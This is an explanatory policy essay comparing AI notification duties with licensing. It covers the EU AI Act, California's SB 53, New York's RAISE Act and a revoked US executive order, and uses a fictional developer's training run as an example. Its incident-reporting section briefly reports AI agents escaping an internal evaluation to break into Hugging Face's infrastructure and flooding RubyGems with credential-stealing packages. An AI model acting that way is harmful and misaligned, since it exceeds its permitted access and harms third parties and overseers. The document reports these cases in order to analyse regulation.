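# Whether AI notification laws without approval power lead to licensing or take its place

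## What a notification duty is, and how it differs from a licence

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a government about an activity. Under some such duties, a company only has to file the required facts and can carry on without waiting for approval. Under a licensing system, the law forbids the activity until an official permits it. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have so far required developers of the most capable AI models to file reports, and the EU also requires them to manage risks. Licensing for these models has only been proposed. Some observers expect that governments that learn what companies are building will end up deciding what they may build. Others expect notification to satisfy the demand for action, so that licensing never comes.

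The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrows the term to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities. A developer produces a frontier model in a training run, in which a large cluster of chips processes text and other data over weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A compute threshold is the number of calculations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the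 Trump administration repealed in January 2025, set one at 10^26.

Lawmakers like this measure because a company can calculate it before the training run begins, when there is no model to test. But it is crude. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regulator can independently check the figures that developers report. A threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover, because better algorithms let smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

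Governments want early notice because they otherwise see very little. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts frontier models with cars and medical devices, which a regulator can buy, take apart and test. Private companies keep the methods behind frontier models as trade secrets, and no settled science predicts what a larger model will be able to do. Notice at release may also come too late because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it, and developers often use new models internally first.

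### Five instruments

*Information-only notification* is a legal duty to tell a government about an activity that does not need the government's approval. A company violates this duty by staying silent or lying, but not by going ahead after an official objects.

*Notice with a waiting period*, also known as a standstill, bars a company from starting the activity until a fixed time after it gives notice. The wait gives officials time, but when it ends the company may start even if they object, unless another law lets them intervene.

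Under *tacit approval*, the activity may begin when the notice period ends unless the government has objected. The US drug law of 1938 worked roughly this way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for the approval of frontier models, recounts that the law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny a new drug.

*Licensing* forbids an activity until the government explicitly permits it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a licence as authorising something "otherwise legally prohibited". The evidence an applicant must provide varies widely. An export licence may depend on an official's assessment of one transaction, while a vaccine maker must submit clinical studies. *Certified Safe* refers to the demanding kind of licensing, in which the regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's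 safety.

A *stop order* is a power to halt or restrict an activity that needed no permission to begin. A legislature can add it to any of the other four instruments. When it accompanies a licence, lawyers usually call it suspension or revocation.

A notification duty and a licence differ in who must act, what happens if the government does nothing, and who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

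| Instrument | Who must act | If the government does nothing | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-only notification | The company files | The activity starts on the company's own date | Nobody has to prove safety or danger; the company must only file truthfully and completely |
| Notice with a waiting period | The company files, then waits | The activity starts when the period ends | As above; a government that wants more must make its case under another law |
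| Tacit approval | The company files and waits; the government must object in time to prevent the start | The activity starts when the period ends | Usually the government, which must give grounds for objecting |
| Licensing | The company applies; the government must decide | The activity never lawfully starts | The company, which must show that it meets the standard |
| Stop order | The government | The activity continues | The government, which must give grounds for the halt |

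Legislatures can combine these types of rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, leaves small training runs free of oversight, requires inspectors' written approval for runs above a "Monitored Threshold", and lets the treaty's technical body pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. It also allows for a presumption of approval for some of the larger runs. This would still be a licence if developers needed written approval to proceed, although the burden of proof would shift to the inspectors. It would be tacit approval if developers could proceed when inspectors did not respond.

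The ranking by strength is based on legal powers, and practice can differ from it. A licensing agency that approves every application restrains companies less than one that receives only notices but has the power to issue stop orders and the staff to use it.

### One training run under each rule

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, plans a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP that will start on 1 March and last ninety days. It files its plans on 15 January. A government analyst who reads the file is troubled that the training data include a large collection of laboratory protocols for work on viruses, and that outside contractors will have access to the servers that hold the weights.

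Under information-only notification, she can telephone the company, warn her minister, alert the security services and look for another statute that covers the problem. The notification duty doesn't require Larkmoor to listen to her, so the company can still start the run on 1 March.

With a sixty-day waiting period, Larkmoor cannot start the run before 16 March, fifteen days later than planned. The government can use the waiting period to negotiate, publish its concerns, seek a court order under another law or, in an extreme case, pass an emergency statute. If none of that succeeds, Larkmoor can start on 16 March even if the government still objects.

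Under tacit approval, the dates stay the same and the analyst's agency can veto the run by objecting, with reasons, before the period ends. Larkmoor might then lock the contractors out and file again. But if the analyst is on leave and nobody else opens the file, the run starts on 16 March as if the agency had approved it.

Under a licence, Larkmoor could not start training until the agency decided. In the scheme in *Certified Safe*, it would need a Training Authorization, and to get one it would have to submit details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow during training, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures. Larkmoor would therefore have to answer the analyst's two worries itself. If the agency were overworked, the delay would harm Larkmoor, whereas under tacit approval training could go ahead unreviewed and put the public at risk.

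In late April, with the run half done, Larkmoor tests a checkpoint, an intermediate copy of the model, and finds that it gives competent advice on making a pathogen more transmissible. None of the first four instruments, taken alone, lets the government do anything about this. Even under licensing, the government would already have given its permission in March. A stop order lets the agency halt the run. Under the draft treaty, a paused run may resume only with approval. If the order follows that rule, Larkmoor needs what amounts to a licence to finish the run, even if it needed none to start.

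### Two hard cases

Hadfield proposes a national registry in which a developer must enter a frontier model before deploying it. As with a licence, deploying without registration would be illegal, but the developer would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. It would only disclose the model's size, its training data, the tests already done and the known risks. Such a scheme is a licence if the office may refuse a truthful and complete filing because it dislikes the contents. Nothing in Hadfield's disclosure rule gives it that right, so the registry is information-only notification with a heavy penalty for not filing. She also adds a stop order to the registry, which she calls an "off-switch". Commercial buyers would have to verify a model's registration, so suspending it would quickly cut off the model's market.

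The same question separates notification duties from licences among older registries, whatever they are called. People who agree to act for a foreign principal in the United States must register with the Department of Justice before acting, but the filing alone satisfies the law. The Environmental Protection Agency also "registers" pesticides, but this is a licence, because the agency weighs the costs and benefits of each product before approving it. The FDA uses both systems, requiring device makers to register and also to get approval for riskier devices before selling them. Guha and colleagues add that if only a few firms can afford the required disclosures, a duty to inform works as a licensing scheme or a ban.

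*Certified Safe* argues that any regulator that can force a recall also controls decisions before release, and so is an approval regulator "in all but name". This is partly right, since a company that fears a recall will ask the regulator before releasing a model. But a regulator that relies on recalls has to notice the danger and act on it, which a licensing regulator does not have to do. A recall also reaches only what the developer still controls, so it can't retrieve copies of a model once the company has published the weights. The claim therefore fits models that run on a company's own servers much better than it fits open ones.

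The other hard case is the "voluntary" notice that firms are afraid to skip. Suppose no statute requires Larkmoor to report anything, but the ministry asking for its plans also awards its biggest contracts, so Larkmoor sends the file. Legally, this is none of the five instruments, because Larkmoor could have refused without breaking any rule. The classification therefore depends on what happens in practice. If Larkmoor files and then releases on its own date, the arrangement works as information-only notification. If it holds models back until an official signals consent, and drops the releases that officials oppose, the arrangement is de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence although no law creates one.

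Evidence of de facto licensing must show that the company is waiting for the government in particular. American drug makers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily, and *Certified Safe* attributes this to the reputational and financial risk of selling a dangerous product. A developer may delay a model for similar reasons, because it fears lawsuits and how customers will react, so a delay alone does not show de facto licensing.

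### The factual question and the value question

People arguing about AI bills often confuse whether notification makes licensing more or less likely with whether licensing is desirable. The first is a factual question about what legislatures and agencies do after a notification law passes. The second is a question of value, though the answer also depends on factual beliefs about the benefits and drawbacks of licences.

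Supporters of licences argue that a licence applies before any harm is done, whereas penalties come afterwards, and some harms would be too large to punish after the fact. Anderljung and colleagues make this argument, but they think licences are warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They also warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Critics doubt that licensing would work. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the article by Guha and colleagues, estimates that establishing a dedicated agency and clear standards would take months, if not years. It also warns that licensing could burden smaller developers, impede safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies.

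People who agree on whether notification leads to licensing can still disagree on whether to support it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and in time may need approval beforehand, as rocket launches do. Someone who believes that licences would entrench the largest firms could expect the same progression and oppose a notification bill for that reason. If notification instead takes the place of licensing, a supporter of licences has grounds to reject it as a token concession, and an opponent has grounds to vote for it. A company's support for a notification bill is therefore weak evidence of its view of licensing unless we know where the company thinks the bill leads.

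Hadfield's position doesn't require an answer to the value question yet. She wants the registry to be the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies the evidence later justifies, though evidence from a registry could also count against creating any. For her, notice has option value because it lets the government learn more while keeping a later choice open.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If notification leads to licensing, regulators should gain powers in steps, mostly through amendments to the law that created the duty. The law would require more detailed reports, then add a waiting period, then a right to object, and then a requirement of permission. The office that receives the notices would gain staff and expertise, and sponsors of later bills would cite information from its files. Above all, jurisdictions with notification laws would adopt approval requirements more often, or sooner,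 than similar jurisdictions without notification laws.

If notification takes the place of licensing, passing a notification law should reduce support for stronger bills. Sponsors would drop licensing proposals or give them up in exchange for a duty to report, and opponents of new powers would argue that existing law already covers the matter. After an accident, legislators would revise the reporting form but still let developers proceed without approval. Some notification laws would forbid further regulation, for instance through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Licensing would appear mainly where no notification law had come first.

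Notification might also have no effect on whether licensing follows. Public alarm can produce a reporting law one year and a licensing law five years later without the first causing the second. In that case, approval powers would follow scandals and elections at the same rate with or without an earlier notification law. People most readily cite cases where licensing came after notification, but these fit this possibility as well as they fit the idea that notification leads to licensing.

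Timing also makes it hard to tell whether notification leads to licensing or replaces it. If a notification law has stood for three years without a licensing law following it, it may have blocked one or may still be preparing the way for one. Notification could even delay licensing in its early years and make it easier to adopt later. The best evidence comes from a serious incident in a field that already has notification, because legislators must then choose publicly between requiring better reports and requiring permission.

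## What AI notification laws require and what powers come with them

Testing these predictions on AI requires knowing what existing laws oblige developers to report and what officials may do with the reports. The four most important regimes are Executive Order 14110 in the United States, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As of December 2026, the EU and Californian laws are in force, the executive order no longer is, and the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

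### Executive Order 14110 and the rule that never became final

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

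The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, would require companies to describe any training under way or planned and the security around it. They would also have to report who owns and holds the model's weights, how they protect those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. An open-ended category covers anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. Anyone who acquires a very large computing cluster would also have to report its location and capacity, even without training a model on it.

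The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey to the companies concerned on 26 January 2024, before there was a rule. Under the proposed rule, a company would have emailed the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing every training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

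Larkmoor, the fictional developer in the earlier example, planned to start training on 1 March. On this schedule the run would have appeared in its notice of the previous 15 October, and the bureau could have received detailed answers by the end of November. But because the notice dates were fixed, if Larkmoor had decided on the run on 20 January, its next notice would not have been due until 15 April, six weeks after training began.

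Either way, the bureau could not have stopped the run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. The section it cited lets the President demand reports, inspect books and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what industry can produce, but gives no power to forbid the activities a company reports. In keeping with this legal basis, department officials wanted to know how many companies were building such models, whether the government should "stimulate development", whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence products, and which dangerous capabilities an adversary might exploit.

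The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised as of November 2024, and the department never issued a final version. Three days after revoking the order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directs agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

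The reporting duty therefore lasted less than fifteen months. Presidents created and revoked it by executive order, whereas only Congress could have repealed a statute. Federal officials have since turned to voluntary arrangements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, recounts that in spring 2026 the White House considered requiring a review of models before release, then in June settled for a voluntary framework.

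### The EU AI Act

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the EU market, to notify the European Commission about models that meet the Act's condition for "systemic risk". A provider must do this without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The notice only has to contain the information that shows the condition is met, so the Commission could learn little from it beyond how much compute was used to train the model.

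Larkmoor's run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP is forty times the European threshold, so at a steady pace it would cross it on its third day. But the two weeks start earlier, because a company that has reserved the chips for such a run already knows that it will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the compute before the main training run begins. In most cases, then, the notice should arrive before training begins. The Act doesn't guarantee this, since the deadline depends on when the company knows it will cross the threshold, not on when the run starts. If Larkmoor settled its plans on 25 February and began on 1 March, it could lawfully notify the Commission on 10 March.

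The Commission's decision after a notice settles only which duties apply to the model, though it can look like approval. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also classify a model as posing systemic risk without having been notified of it. A provider whose argument fails may still train and release its model if it evaluates the model, assesses and reduces its systemic risks, secures it against theft and reports serious incidents.

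The detailed reporting requirements come from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, their safety framework, a document describing how they identify and reduce severe risks. They also promise a report on each model with systemic risk, setting out the risks found, the safeguards adopted and the case for release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore first read a developer's safety case on the day the public gets the model. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health,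 with five days for theft of a model's weights.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until its powers of investigation and punishment started on 2 August 2026. It may now demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it may require access to the model, including its source code. It may then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

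A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that fails to notify, gives misleading information or denies access. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This is a stop order in the sense used here, but a limited one, because the Act refers to restricting a model's availability on the market, which doesn't clearly cover stopping a training run. In the earlier example, Larkmoor found halfway through training that its model gave competent advice on making a pathogen more transmissible. The Commission could demand the test results, examine the model and press for safeguards. Its power to block the model would be clearest when Larkmoor offered it in Europe.

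Legislators enacted the notification requirement and the enforcement powers in 2024, in a single law with staggered starting dates, so the one-year gap between them is not a case of notification leading to stronger powers. A better test will be whether legislators later add a power to approve models, and what reasons they give.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines two classes of company. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York later adopted both classes, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI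 Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states' laws also require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

Under that definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

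A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified model. The basic report is brief and covers matters such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

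Companies publish these documents on their websites instead of sending them to an official, so the state learns about a new model when everyone else does. Many companies already published similar material in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the law. CSIS concludes that state bills that mirror industry practice have become law while more burdensome ones have failed.

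A company doesn't need to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the requirement applies on release, which means making the model available to someone else. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing.

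Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws, unlike a draft federal bill, generally require actual harm before an incident must be reported. Under the state definition, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied Larkmoor's weights but had not yet used them, SB 53 would not require a report, whereas a signatory of the European code would have five days to send one. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

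The Office of Emergency Services can read all this, share it with other authorities and publish anonymised summaries. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Neither can order a company to run a test, delay a release or switch off a model. SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

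One provision of SB 53 goes beyond requiring information, by making it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework. Suppose Larkmoor's framework rules out releasing any model that gives competent advice on making pathogens more transmissible. Releasing such a model would then be illegal, under a ban that Larkmoor itself had written. But Larkmoor may revise the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. It could drop the ban, release the model the same week and publish its justification later. The press and Larkmoor's customers might punish it, but the state would have no clear ground for objecting to the change itself.

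### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The 2025 text prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that text with California's model of frameworks and reports and added duties that California lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also deal with a new office, and the largest must register with it.

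The registration rule is the closest thing to a licence in the American laws. Section 1428 of the final bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even partly, without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying its share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the same words from the state's legal code.

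It does not need the office's consent, however. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its principal owners and three people whom officials can contact, but contains nothing about what any model can do. The Act imposes no waiting period after filing, and the office cannot reject a truthful and complete statement because it considers a model dangerous. This is information-only notification under the test applied earlier to Hadfield's proposed registry. Because companies must file before "developing" a model, Larkmoor would have to be on the register before it began training, but it wouldn't have to mention the run.

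The office has some room to ask for more. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", a phrase without an obvious limit, and the office may write rules that add reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly use these powers to ask about planned training runs. Requiring permission for those runs would be much harder to justify, because every example the Act gives of an additional requirement concerns information.

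The penalty for failing to register is small. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of its costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for failures such as missing a required document, concealing an incident or breaking the company's own framework. Another New York statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. Lawyers might try to use it against a developer that persistently refused to file. If the court agreed, its order would be based on the breach of the reporting law, and the company could end the dispute by filing.

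The National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, explains that the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A new laboratory with billions in investment but few sales could train a model above the threshold. It would then have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the Act's own penalty clause would not apply if it did neither.

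The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services, receives the notifications. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with California's choice of an emergency-management agency and notes the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The department also licenses banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, so it has experience granting and refusing permission. Large developers pay for DIGIT through the pro rata charge, which covers the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act.

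The office is only now hiring full-time staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report from September 2026, describes its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department employees with relevant expertise were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time staff within months.

DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send, and may pass them to other agencies, including the attorney general. Large developers will also send it quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as in California. New York's freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to the reports or the summaries, so the public will see only aggregated, anonymised information in an annual report starting in January 2028. That report must also include any changes to the Act that the office recommends, so the office can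 use it to ask the legislature for stronger powers.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against those that don't.

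The Act may soon change. Governor Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would add independent audits, which Illinois law will require, and could limit the computing power companies use. Neither the kill switch requirement nor this proposal is law. Federal action could instead weaken the Act. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider burdensome, and DWT names the New York and California laws as likely targets. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill analysed by the Future of Privacy Forum, would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years.

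### The four regimes compared

The table sets out each regime's powers as the legal texts define them. The entries for the executive order describe the rule as the Commerce Department proposed it.

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Notice before training | Notice before release | Waiting period | Stop order | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | Ended January 2025; no final rule | Yes, for runs planned within six months | No separate notice; test results on request after a quarterly filing | No | No | No |
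| EU AI Act | In force; Commission has enforcement powers since August 2026 | Usually, but the deadline depends on when the company knows it will cross the threshold | Signatories of the Code report by the day of release, or shortly after in some cases | No | Yes, over availability on the EU market | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No filing; the company publishes a report by the day of release | No | No | No |
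| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The company registers but need not report the run | No filing; the company publishes a report by the day of release | No | No | No |

No regime in the table has ever required a developer to wait for a fixed period or for an official's approval. Only the European Commission can take a model off the market, and only after a process of requests and, in many cases, evaluation. American rules now give officials later notice than they once did. The federal order would have given them months of warning about a training run, but under the state laws that followed, they can read about a model on the day of its release.

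This affects how close each regime is to licensing. The EU already requires early notice and has a supervisory office and the power to restrict models, so legislators could create a licence by forbidding release until the Commission has reviewed the developer's report. California and New York would first have to require companies to send their plans or test results to an official before acting. New York's register would make that easier, since it already identifies the large developers and gives the state a contact at each one.

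## The argument that notification prepares the way for licensing

People who see notification as a stepping stone expect most such laws to leave behind something that a licensing agency could use, as New York's register would. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments know too little about frontier models to regulate them well, and notices supply part of what they lack.
2. Handling notices builds regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise and legal powers that let an agency judge what it is told and act on it.
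3. With that knowledge and capacity, legislators could later write a licensing law that costs less and covers the right companies.
4. A government that collects notices therefore keeps the choice of licensing open while it learns more.

A government could accept all four claims and never license anything, because it can keep the option of licensing open without using it. Anyone who predicts licensing also needs to explain why governments would move from one step to the next.

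### Three versions of the argument

Anderljung and colleagues advised governments in 2023 to consider increasing their visibility into AI development immediately, while reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities. Governments could gain this visibility through voluntary disclosure by companies, mandatory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Without visibility, they warn, regulators may choose the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. They also want governments to invest early in safety standards, in tests that show whether a model meets them, and in expert staff, because an agency that knows much less than the companies it supervises is easily captured by them. They do not predict that reporting will lead to licensing.

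Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024. He describes how companies' duties to report four things, which they already had to report or might soon have to, could each grow.

| What companies report at first | What could follow | Where it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | A structured case that the run is acceptably safe | A regulator approves the run |
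| Protection of model weights against theft | Stricter, codified security standards | Companies work with their state's security agencies |
| Large data centres and foreign computing jobs | Anonymised usage reports to auditors | Regulators inspect the sites |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | Tests by independent bodies | A regulator authorises release |

Two of the four tracks end in permission, and Belfield also explains what could move governments along them. Early structures, he writes, "will generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". A duty to report training runs, for example, gives officials a reason to worry about secret runs. They then want reports on data centres, and later a way to verify those reports. His evidence for this pressure is mostly an analogy with nuclear energy, where states built up an international regime over decades.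 The American duties he started from ended four months after he wrote, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

The third version of the argument comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the evidence later policymakers will need. They think officials can use better information when they buy AI, design policy and decide where to spend a limited enforcement budget. Reports on companies' safety practices, for instance, help to show whether further rules are needed to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The argument supports gathering this evidence before deciding on further rules, and the evidence could show that none are needed. The group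 takes no position on any particular bill.

### Whether the information arrives

Duties to report AI incidents are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European duty had its first prominent test in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the EU's AI Office.

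It is doubtful that the Act clearly required the report. In 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, set out the problem in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Providers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition of that term for AI systems, meaning products that put a model to some use. They added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared and never adapted the definition. Under it, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

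- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nobody was hurt. Harm to property is the closest fit, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

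The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, but neither document binds a court. Separate draft guidance from the Commission explains the four outcomes in more detail, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk AI systems, not the duty on frontier models.

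Unreleased models raise a further difficulty, because the Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Sol's involvement gave the clearer legal ground for a report, and on LawAI's reading the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

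OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, the public software library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Three incidents at one company are a small sample, and all of them began before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for failing to report. Reporting may improve now that it has this power, but fines can't address incidents that fall outside the definition, because companies have no duty to report them. LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that the definition covers attacks by models and to clarify whether it covers near misses. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, as aviation does by protecting those who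 come forward from sanctions.

California's SB 53 has other gaps besides its high thresholds for harm. LawAI points out that a developer's report can be very brief. It need only describe and date the incident, explain why the law covers it and disclose any internal use. The law does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use cover only the assessments the developer chose to make, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. The duty to report incidents also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it is unclear from public data whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach was that large.

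These gaps offer a small test of Belfield's claim that reporting laws create pressure to close loopholes. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents that includes loss of control over a model. LawAI has proposed adding near misses and giving the state power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish findings. If legislators agreed, the emergency office could investigate incidents, but no company would need its permission for anything. In this case there is real pressure to close loopholes, but so far it has been for better reporting rather than licensing.

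Even with a perfect definition, a company can report only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new and complex technology, especially its risks, so they want outsiders to test models as well. Notices work best for facts that a company has on file, such as the size of a training run, the security around it and the names of the people in charge, and would not cover a dangerous capability that nobody has tested for.

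### Whether handling notices teaches officials to judge risk

Some notices require little judgment from the officials who read them. An EU notification may contain only the evidence that a model has crossed the compute threshold, and New York's disclosure statement lists names and addresses. An official could process these for years without learning much. Incident reports and safety frameworks are harder to review because the official has to decide whether the company's account is credible.

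Even that may not teach an official how to examine a model. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted by the Associated Press in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the agent made the right booking, but an evaluator would have to go through every step to find a serious mistake it made on the way. People learn to do this by testing agents, and reading a company's summary of its own tests is a poor substitute.

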